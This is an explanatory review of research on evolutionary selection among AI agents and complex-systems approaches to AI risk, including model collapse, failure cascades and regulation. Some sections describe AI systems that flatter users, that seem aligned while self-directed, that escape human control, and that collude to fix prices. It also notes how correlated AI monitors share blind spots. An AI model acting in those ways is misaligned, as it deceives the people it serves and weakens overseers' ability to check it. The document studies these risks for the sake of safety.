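The surviving prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" when errors were heavily penalized, and "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" when token use was. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. The population may still have been changing at that point, because the average agent was still losing 60 units a round.

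Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although wrong answers carried no extra charge. This happened because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, which change together through a shared cause. A language model calculates more reliably when it writes out its working, which takes more tokens. Across 1,751 agents, average accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Charging for tokens therefore created a negative covariance between accuracy and fitness, and the selection term in the Price equation depends on that covariance whatever its cause.

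The neutral condition helps estimate the transmission term. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without selection, probably because Claude tended to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrote them. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. Some of the improvement in the market with fines may therefore come from rewriting. We can't simply subtract the 29 points, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round, compared with two in the neutral condition, so its prompts were rewritten fewer times.

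Selection made a difference in both markets. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, and significantly lower with token charges. The evidence is stronger for token charges, because selection lowered accuracy while rewriting raised it. However, the longer answers in the market with fines could come from rewriting alone.

These results support only limited conclusions about AI in real markets. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy and token use were linked. That link would probably disappear if the agents had calculators, because they could then be both brief and correct. The buyers in the experiment also paid as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Real customers would leave a service that was wrong 90% of the time if they could check its answers, so the token market is a better model for work that nobody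 checks, or that people can judge only much later. The study used one language model and selected among prompts without changing the model.

The experiment shows that selection can damage a useful trait without anyone, including the AI, intending it. How often this happens depends on how many important traits are correlated with the ones buyers measure. Pilgrim and colleagues mention two possible examples from AI training. Training models to write insecure code has made them misbehave much more broadly, and training them to win human approval has made them flatter people at the expense of accuracy.

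### Harm without selfishness

Pilgrim and colleagues compare their inaccurate agents, which are cheap to run, with the selfish AI that Hendrycks warns about. The comparison fits Hendrycks's broad definition, which counts a system as selfish if it spreads at others' expense, whatever its intentions. But an agent that does multiplication poorly and gives short answers isn't seeking power or protecting itself.

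Selection may even favour submissiveness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that organisms evolved a drive for control because they had to compete for resources, while people select AI for being useful to them. The likely result is sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing the user. A sycophantic AI system could confirm someone's unrealistic beliefs or unhealthy emotions and make them more extreme. The argument is persuasive for chatbots whose success depends on satisfied users. But the paper goes too far in claiming that nothing in AI's selective pressures would produce a desire for control, because people also select agents for winning contracts, making money and fighting wars, where control over resources can help.

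Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 article in the journal Philosophy of Science is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn that AI systems may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways, so Ramsey and Tao accept the danger but reject selfishness, the usual explanation for it.

The evidence from the token market supports their view. A developer who tested the silent calculators for selfish motives would have found nothing wrong, but a simple check of their answers would have revealed the problem. Deception in Harris's model also spreads because evaluators reward it, even though the AI systems have no concern for survival. Selfishness would matter more if AI systems controlled their own copying. A system that took computing power from others could then spread even if no customer or developer wanted it.

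### Cooperation among copies

Selection can also favour generosity, although the result varies between models. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a donor game. In each round, an agent could give some of its resources to a partner, who received twice the amount. No two agents met again, so a donor could benefit only through its reputation, which later partners could judge from a short record of recent donations. If everyone gave everything, agents would end up with an average of 30,720 units. But an agent did better in the short run by keeping its resources and accepting gifts.

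After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next generation. Over ten generations, cooperation grew among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash and declined for GPT-4o. The models are from 2024, so the ranking is out of date, but the experiment shows that the same selection rule can produce different traits in different models.

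Even the Claude groups succeeded in only three of five runs. In the first generation, agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources in the successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there may be a threshold below which cooperation can't get started. If so, this is path dependence, but five runs are very weak evidence for it.

The researchers also let agents punish a partner by spending some of their own resources to reduce the partner's. Having this option seemed to help the Claude groups, which used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters, and their groups became much poorer.

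Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, the agents in this experiment knew the rules and their goal, so they could reason about strategy. The experiment also had no neutral condition with random survival, which makes it hard to separate the effects of selection from those of transmission. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so cooperation might have risen or fallen even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility and propose a test in which new agents face a fixed background population. They also point out that cooperation isn't always desirable, since agents for rival firms could cooperate to fix prices.

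### When it pays an AI lineage to help people

In the donor game, agents help one another. Lo and Zhao instead ask when selection would lead AI systems to help people, even if helping slows the systems' growth. They call an AI system aligned when it uses part of its resources to provide a service to people, and self-directed when it uses all of them to copy itself. These labels describe behaviour, not motives.

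Helping people gives a lineage of AI systems an advantage only if people favour the systems that helped them. If an AI system makes society richer and society then buys more computers for every AI system, its self-directed rivals benefit equally without putting any resources into helping.

They may have a chance to do so after a failure. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one fault or power shortage can disable them all. Suppose that such a shock occurs in 5% of generations, where a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. In normal generations, self-directed copies double in number, while aligned ones multiply by 1.8 because their service costs 10% of their growth. After a shock, people restore every aligned copy and no self-directed ones:

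| Lineage | Normal generation | Generation with a shock | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | × 2.0 | × 0 | Dies out |
| Half aligned | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | 78% |
| All aligned | × 1.8 | × 1.0 | 75% |

Self-directed copies leave the most descendants on average, 1.9 compared with 1.76 for aligned ones. But growth multiplies across generations, so a lineage made up only of self-directed copies ends the first time a shock leaves them all without descendants. A lineage with both kinds keeps some of the rapid growth, and its aligned copies insure it against the shocks. After 100 generations, we can expect it to be about five times as large as a fully aligned lineage.

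If people help only after shocks, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. Here p is the chance of a shock and c is the cost of alignment. The targeting accuracy, s, is the chance that people restore an aligned copy, and they mistakenly restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to people's capacity to restore it, is h. The formula holds when s is above one half. With p = 5% and c = 10%, it gives these shares:

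| Targeting accuracy | AI can't restore itself (h = 0) | AI has a fifth of people's capacity (h = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

Selection favours zero alignment if targeting accuracy is below about 74%. This threshold rises to about 92% if shocks occur in only 1% of generations. If shocks occur in 5% of generations and AI's own capacity is at least 53% of people's, selection favours zero alignment even with perfect targeting, because the insurance no longer provides a net benefit.

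Regular rewards are more effective than help after rare failures. If people also reward aligned systems in normal generations, selection favours full alignment whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is accuracy, B is the reward and c is the growth lost to alignment, with B and c measured as fractions of a system's normal growth. With 90% accuracy and a 10% loss of growth, a reward of 12.5% is enough. At that accuracy, help after rare failures would produce only 38% alignment.

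Partial alignment may not be enough for people to survive. In the model, aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink. If the two effects are equally strong and AI's influence can grow without limit, people eventually need more than half of AI activity to be aligned in order to survive. The 31% in the table would not be enough if AI could keep growing without human help. An AI population that depends entirely on people for repairs would be less dangerous, because a shrinking human population would restore fewer AI systems after each shock.

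The advantage of mixing also depends on copies acting independently. Lo and Zhao show that if every copy in a lineage did the same thing in each generation, a pure strategy would normally do best. This is a serious limitation, because copies of one model often respond alike to similar situations. Selection is also slow. In simulations that start with a highly aligned population and then end human control, the median time to get close to the favoured mixture ranges from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. At two training cycles a year, that is 300 to 1,100 years, and developers would probably have redesigned AI many times by then.

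Targeting can also fail because people don't check which systems deserve help. Checking takes effort, and people who don't check may enjoy the same benefits. Lo and Zhao treat the willingness to check as a heritable human trait, and in their model, selection eliminates it if the benefits are fully shared. That is a poor description of how societies decide to evaluate AI, since a government can pay inspectors from taxes. But companies and countries, like individuals, do have an incentive to leave the checking to others.

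Harsher penalties don't reliably make up for poor evaluation. Suppose evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems they assess, and penalise systems they judge to be self-directed by cutting their growth. Suppose also that genuine alignment reduces growth by 10%, merely appearing aligned by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. In the model, genuinely aligned systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below this range, self-directed systems grow fastest. Above it, systems that merely appear aligned do, because their appearance protects them from the penalties that genuinely aligned systems sometimes receive by mistake. If evaluators halve their error rate and the other assumptions stay the same, genuinely aligned systems grow fastest at any penalty above about 11%.

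## Does a complex-systems view improve the assessment of AI risk?

Risk assessors usually list the hazards, estimate how likely and harmful each one is, and deal with the worst first. This can underrate a hazard that looks minor but makes another more likely. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) points out that attackers could combine AI models that are each safe alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) analyses six catastrophic risks separately but acknowledges that real ones would interact. Researchers who start from the interactions have found a surprising result about AI models that train on one another's output. For most other AI risks, they still rely on analogies or models of other systems.

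### Models that learn from one another

AI models that train on earlier models' output can lose rare skills by chance. They can also inherit errors, which may grow from one generation to the next. When this feedback makes models steadily worse, researchers call it model collapse.

Published results seem to conflict on how much artificial data it takes to harm a model. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can stop a model from improving. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found in large experiments that a single round of training on artificial data doesn't necessarily make language models worse, although training on textbook-style data did produce signs of collapse.

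Most research on model collapse follows one model at a time. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, instead draw a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. A model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. Sources of real data and models that never retrain are stable. A retrained model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Wu and colleagues proved, for linear regression and many other statistical methods, that a retrained model collapses if and only if it is unstable or a chain of arrows leads to it from an unstable model.

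A model can therefore collapse even if nearly all its training data are real. The simplest case has three models that each estimate a single average. Model A trains only on its own output. Model B trains on 10% real data and 90% its own output, and model C on 90% real data and 10% output from A. If V is the expected squared error relative to a model trained on real data alone, then in round t

A: Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ + 1

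B: Vₜ = 0.9² × Vₜ₋₁ + 1

C: Vₜ = 0.1² × (A's Vₜ₋₁) + 1

The 1 is new sampling error, and the other term is inherited error. All three models start at V = 1.

| Rounds of retraining | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 101 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 5.3 | 11 |

In the long run, B's error levels off because real data keep correcting it, while C's error grows forever because A's does. An evaluator who checked each developer separately would probably look at the share of real data, approve C and worry about B. The evaluator could learn that C's error will keep growing only by asking where A gets its data.

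Looking only at the network would be the opposite mistake. C is more accurate than B for the first 426 rounds, which is more than two centuries at two rounds a year. The network shows which models will eventually collapse, but how fast they collapse depends on the proportions of data. The theorem also assumes that developers never change their sources, but a developer who tested A's output against real data would probably stop using that output. We also need experiments on individual models to learn which kinds of artificial data do harm.

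The network analysis is most useful when one developer's decision affects the others. In another example from Wu and colleagues, five models learn from one another without collapsing because the first never retrains. If the first starts to learn from the second, all five collapse, even though the third also uses real data and the other four developers have changed nothing. Assessing the risk of each of those four separately would not reveal the change.

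This case has a mathematical model, and Wu and colleagues report that experiments, including some on standard image datasets, support it. But developers seldom disclose whose output they train on, so outsiders can't map the network for commercial AI.

### Cascades and tipping points

Suppose ten hospitals use AI systems that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is practically zero. If all ten depend on the same model and any failure affects them all at once, the chance is 1%. A list of each hospital's risk of failure would look the same in both cases. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the second case a monoculture effect.

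Failures can also cause one another. If each failure triggers R others on average, and R is below 1, the expected total from a single failure is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

This gives 2 failures for R = 0.5, 10 for R = 0.9 and 100 for R = 0.99. Above R = 1, a single failure can spread through much of the network. R = 1 is therefore a tipping point, a threshold at which a small change produces a very different outcome. Adding a few connections may do little harm when R is low but a great deal when it is close to 1.

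Engineers have studied such cascades in power grids. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*, describe how a power cut can disable internet connections and so cause further power cuts. They suggest that AI could create a similar loop if it controlled the water supply that cools the data centres it runs on. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured R for AI systems. Operators could start to measure it by recording which failures caused which others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives the example of a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-driven grid, and describes research on these risks as only beginning.

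Some claims about tipping points in AI are only analogies. Kolt and colleagues compare the sudden appearance of new abilities to water freezing. They mention that OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the FrontierMath problems in late 2024, while earlier models had solved 2%. A jump like that can happen without a threshold in the model. If a problem takes ten steps and a model's reliability on each step rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the problem rises from 11% to 60%.

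### Normal accidents

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down after a valve stuck open and a misleading indicator made it appear closed. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee, and tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes seldom turn into disasters.

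Perrow also warned that safety devices can add to a system's complexity. AI developers face a version of this problem when they use AI models to check other AI models. If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, together they miss only 1%. If both run on the same model and have the same blind spots, together they still miss 10%, and staff may trust the system more than they should.

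Perrow's theory rests on case studies and has no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so analysts can easily conclude after an accident that the system must have been high in both. The claim that accidents are inevitable also seems too strong, because aircraft carriers and air traffic control have good safety records despite complex, fast-moving operations.

Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside brought this tradition of accident research to AI safety in 2022. They argued that developers should attend to conditions that make many kinds of accident more likely, rather than look for a single root cause. These conditions include pressure to deliver quickly, frequent false alarms, a lack of overlapping defences and a poor safety culture. The advice is sensible, but in practice it replaces a list of hazards with a list of conditions. It is also hard to test, since nobody can run a controlled trial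 of ways to prevent a global catastrophe.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

Most well-known accounts of existential risk from AI involve an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until one more causes an irreversible collapse.

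The main illustration is a scenario set in 2040. By then AI has spread disinformation, eroded privacy, destroyed many jobs and made household devices easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents, and markets crash. People no longer trust what they read, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The order of events could matter because one harm can reduce society's resilience to the next. Suppose that the chance of a shock exceeding society's resilience r is e^(−r). With a resilience of 7, about one shock in 1,100 exceeds it. If disinformation and unemployment reduce resilience to 3, about one in 20 does. Someone who rated disinformation as a moderate harm and a blackout as a remote threat would miss that disinformation had helped make a blackout 55 times as likely to exceed society's resilience.

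These numbers are invented, and Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment without equations. The hardest step to justify is the permanent collapse. To the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that harm spreads quickly than that societies can't recover. Connections also let unharmed regions send help. Disruptions accumulate only if the next one arrives before society has recovered from the last, and we need data to know how often that happens.

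Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons and unemployment.
- Interactions will make the total much worse than the sum of the separate harms.
- The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI system pursues its goals without limit. The argument can therefore worry people who find takeover scenarios far-fetched. It also differs from gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may keep working but stop serving people.

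Bales aims to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but it doesn't give us a probability. Some interactions reduce harm. For example, surveillance that violates people's rights might also catch someone making a biological weapon. To estimate the combined effect of ten harms, we would need the direction and size of the effect in each of the 45 pairs, before considering larger groups.

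### Could early-warning signals from ecology work for AI?

Kasirzadeh wants regulators to watch for signs that society is approaching a critical threshold, but says that nobody yet knows what those signs would be for AI. Ecologists have a candidate. As some ecosystems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances. If x is the distance from the normal state, we can write

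xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + noise

where a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. If the noise has variance s², the variance of x settles at

s² / (1 − a²)

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3s² to 5.3s², and at a = 0.99 it reaches 50s². The correlation between successive observations, which equals a, also rises. Researchers can look for both changes without knowing where the threshold is.

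Model B's errors follow the same equation, where a is the share of its training data that comes from its own output, currently 90%. If its developer cut the share of real data from 10% to 1%, its squared error would rise from 5.3 to 50 and each error would last longer. Larger and longer-lasting errors could therefore, in principle, warn of model collapse.

Getting enough data is difficult. To distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7, researchers need at least about 120 observations before the change and as many after it. Collecting them would take 120 years with two rounds of retraining a year, or eight months with daily records. The method is therefore better suited to daily data on outages, recovery times or automated trading than to a series of model releases.

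The records must also measure the same thing throughout, and conditions must change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover. AI companies update their models every few months, so a rise in variance might come from an update rather than an approaching tipping point. A sudden attack on a healthy system would give no warning of this kind.

### Proposals for regulators

In *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, Kondor, Hafez and colleagues (2024) criticise risk matrices, which rate hazards by likelihood and severity, because the matrices usually start from known risks and can hardly represent interactions. Their main example is the algorithm that graded British school leavers in 2020, when COVID-19 forced the government to cancel exams. Teachers' predictions would have given 13.9% of students the top grade, compared with 7.7% previously,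 so the exam regulator Ofqual adjusted the grades using past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than they could reasonably have expected. The adjustment hurt schools in disadvantaged areas most and benefited private-school students most.

Ofqual had made fairness a central aim and had checked for bias in advance, so it already knew about the risk. Kondor and colleagues argue that Ofqual gave too little attention to existing inequalities. They recommend that experts and affected people examine the models together in small groups, a method that had helped a flood-prone British community find a solution it could accept. The case supports consulting students and teachers, but it is weaker evidence for complexity science, because a careful comparison of errors by type of school might have revealed the problem without it.

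Kondor and colleagues also simulate a professional network of 2,000 people, 30% of them from a minority. An algorithm ranks people by their connections, and highly ranked people then attract more connections. Over 60 rounds, the minority's share of the top tenth fell from 23.4% to 21.8%, or by about three people out of 200. Most of the shortfall from 30% was there from the start, though without a model people could easily assume that the feedback was the main cause.

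In 2024, a study group convened by New America, a US think tank, considered international institutions. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, by LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, advises policymakers to look for feedback loops, indirect effects, points where a small intervention has a large effect, and conflicts between individuals and larger groups. It proposes a global observatory to track AI risks and incidents, hotlines between rival states, and public computing centres for researchers. It also recommends three layers of accountability: transparency, voluntary standards and liability law.

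One could support most of these ideas without complexity theory. The theory contributes most to the argument about liability. LaForge and colleagues oppose a blanket liability exemption for AI because court cases provide feedback that lets society discover the limits of acceptable behaviour as a technology changes.

Kolt and colleagues propose that regulators should be able to intervene early and at scale, that their institutions should adapt to new information, and that they should set risk thresholds that allow action before the evidence is complete. For example, regulators could tighten a standard on the basis of worrying interim results from a safety test. They also criticise the European Union's AI Act for treating "systemic risk" as little more than large-scale harm, without considering how failures spread.

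The case for acting early depends on how harm grows. If it doubles every week, a four-week delay makes it 16 times as large. If it grows by a fixed amount each week, the same delay adds only four weeks' worth. Kolt and colleagues argue that the costs of early intervention often grow steadily in this second way, so precaution can pass a cost-benefit test when harm spreads exponentially. But the benefits of a technology can compound too, and then delaying it sacrifices more than it first seems to. Regulators also have to judge which kind of growth they face early on, when they have the least data. Kolt and colleagues leave setting thresholds for particular cases to future work.

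LaForge and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, in which policymakers panic about a new ability and regulate it in a way that locks in more dangerous features. Rules that expire unless renewed would reduce both risks. Still, two groups with the same theory emphasise opposite dangers, so a regulator can't determine when to act from the theory alone.

### The charge of vagueness

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks that complex-systems thinking is "usually a trap". He made the remark in *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, a dialogue that Nora Ammann (2023) published on the forum. Habryka had several times worked hard to understand papers in the field, but concluded that they had no real content. Sciences advance when researchers share a method for settling questions, such as experiment or proof, and Habryka couldn't identify one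 in complex-systems research. He also asked what successes the field had produced.

Ammann agreed that some complex-systems work is hollow, but argued that the field has shared methods, such as the mathematics of networks and of systems that change over time, which it applies across subjects. It also guards against a common error, in which researchers hold the environment fixed to simplify a problem and then forget that they did so. This is a good reason to take the field seriously in AI safety, because a model that behaves well in a laboratory may behave differently among millions of users and other AI systems.

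The dialogue's most specific example of success was an index of how complex a country's economy is, which reportedly predicts growth better than measures of governance or education. Habryka suspected the comparison was unfair, looked for a rebuttal, found none and became slightly less sceptical. Ammann conceded that there were fewer visible successes than one would expect, although other sciences may absorb the successful ideas. By the end, Habryka accepted some of the basic premises but doubted that a separate field was the best way to use them.

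The field's supporters don't agree on what a complex system is. Kolt and colleagues use a broad definition based on many interacting parts. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, the best-known centre for this research, excludes hurricanes because they contain no internal representation of their surroundings (from a podcast quoted in comments on the dialogue). Baker (2024) finds the field promising but complains in *On Complexity Science* that people in it never explain plainly what it is about.

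The charge of vagueness is fair when someone says that AI is approaching a tipping point but can't say what to measure. The theorem on model collapse, however, makes definite predictions that an experiment could contradict. Adding interactions to a model can also make its predictions worse, as an extra factor did in one of the formulas for forecasting costs.

One commenter on the dialogue wanted researchers to apply different methods to the same problem and compare the answers. For AI risk, this could be a hindcast in which two teams receive the same records of AI incidents up to a past date. One team would list hazards and rate each separately, while the other would map which systems depend on which. Both would then forecast the following year's failures, including how many systems failed together.
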